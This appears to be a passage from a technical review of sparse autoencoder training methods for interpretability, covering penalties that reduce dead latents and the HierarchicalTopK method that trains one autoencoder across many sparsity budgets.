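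This label-based measure could rise just because firing becomes less even. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, or about 50 per class. With 32 active latents per image, the average latent fires on 195 images, at most about 26% of which can belong to one class. An average of 0.384 is possible only if many latents fire on far fewer images, so others must fire on more. If a penalty concentrated firing in a few dense latents, the remaining ones would tend to score higher.

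For SigLIP2 on Open Images at $k = 64$, the first penalty lowered the number of dead latents from 140 to 83, while the second raised it to 254. The penalties had to be restricted to latents selected in the batch. When Jacquier and colleagues applied the first penalty to every latent for CLIP on Open Images at $k = 32$, the number of dead latents rose from 40 to 2,514.

The restriction probably helps rare latents most. With 2,048 images per batch, a latent selected on one image in 10,000 avoids the penalty in about 81% of batches. However, Jacquier and colleagues did not break their results down by firing frequency, so their better average scores do not show that rare features are recovered better.

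### One SAE trained at many budgets

Training fits a TopK SAE to one particular number of active latents. Gao and colleagues found that keeping many more latents after training than during it made reconstruction substantially worse. Both of Jacquier and colleagues' penalties removed this effect, and the second also reduced reconstruction error when they kept fewer latents than in training.

Training at several budgets addresses the problem more directly. Gao and colleagues added the loss at $4k$ to the loss at $k$, with a weight of one eighth, which fixed the problem but made reconstruction at $k$ slightly worse. Zaigrajew (2025) combined losses at several budgets in an SAE for CLIP. HierarchicalTopK, the method proposed in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, uses every budget from 1 up to a maximum $K$:

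$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ latents with the highest scores. In the "Canada" example with $K = 4$, the errors for one to four latents are 21, 5, 1 and 0, so the loss is 6.75. Computing the error at only every eighth budget works just as well.

This loss gives more weight to higher-ranked latents. With $K = 128$, the top latent is part of all 128 reconstructions, while the 100th is part of only 29. A latent whose feature is always weak therefore has less influence on training than it would under ordinary TopK with $k = 128$.

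The experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a billion tokens of web text and 65,536 latents. A single HierarchicalTopK SAE with $K = 128$ reconstructed activations as well as or better than separate TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs at every number of active latents up to 128. It scored about as well on automated interpretability with 128 active latents as with 32, whereas TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained with 128 scored lower than those trained with 32.

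The study also counted "almost dead" latents, defined as those active on fewer than one token in 100,000. At 128 active latents, HierarchicalTopK, TopK and BatchTopK had similar numbers of them. When the budget was lowered to 64 and then 32 after training, the number of almost dead latents grew faster for BatchTopK than for HierarchicalTopK.

Some growth is unavoidable, because going from 128 to 32 places cuts the average firing frequency from 0.20% to 0.05%. How much further the count rises depends on where latents rank when they fire. Under per-token selection, a latent that always ranks between 33rd and 128th never fires at a budget of 32, however common its feature is. HierarchicalTopK trains latents to rank high when they fire, so more of them still fire at 32. The similar counts at 128 suggest that it does not bring more latents into use at its full budget.

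HierarchicalTopK does not seem to make firing more even either. With 128 active latents, its firing frequencies were skewed towards lower values than those of the other SAEs. Since the frequencies still add up to 128, a smaller group of latents must fire more often to make up the difference. The low frequencies could mean that more latents represent rare features, but the study did not test this.
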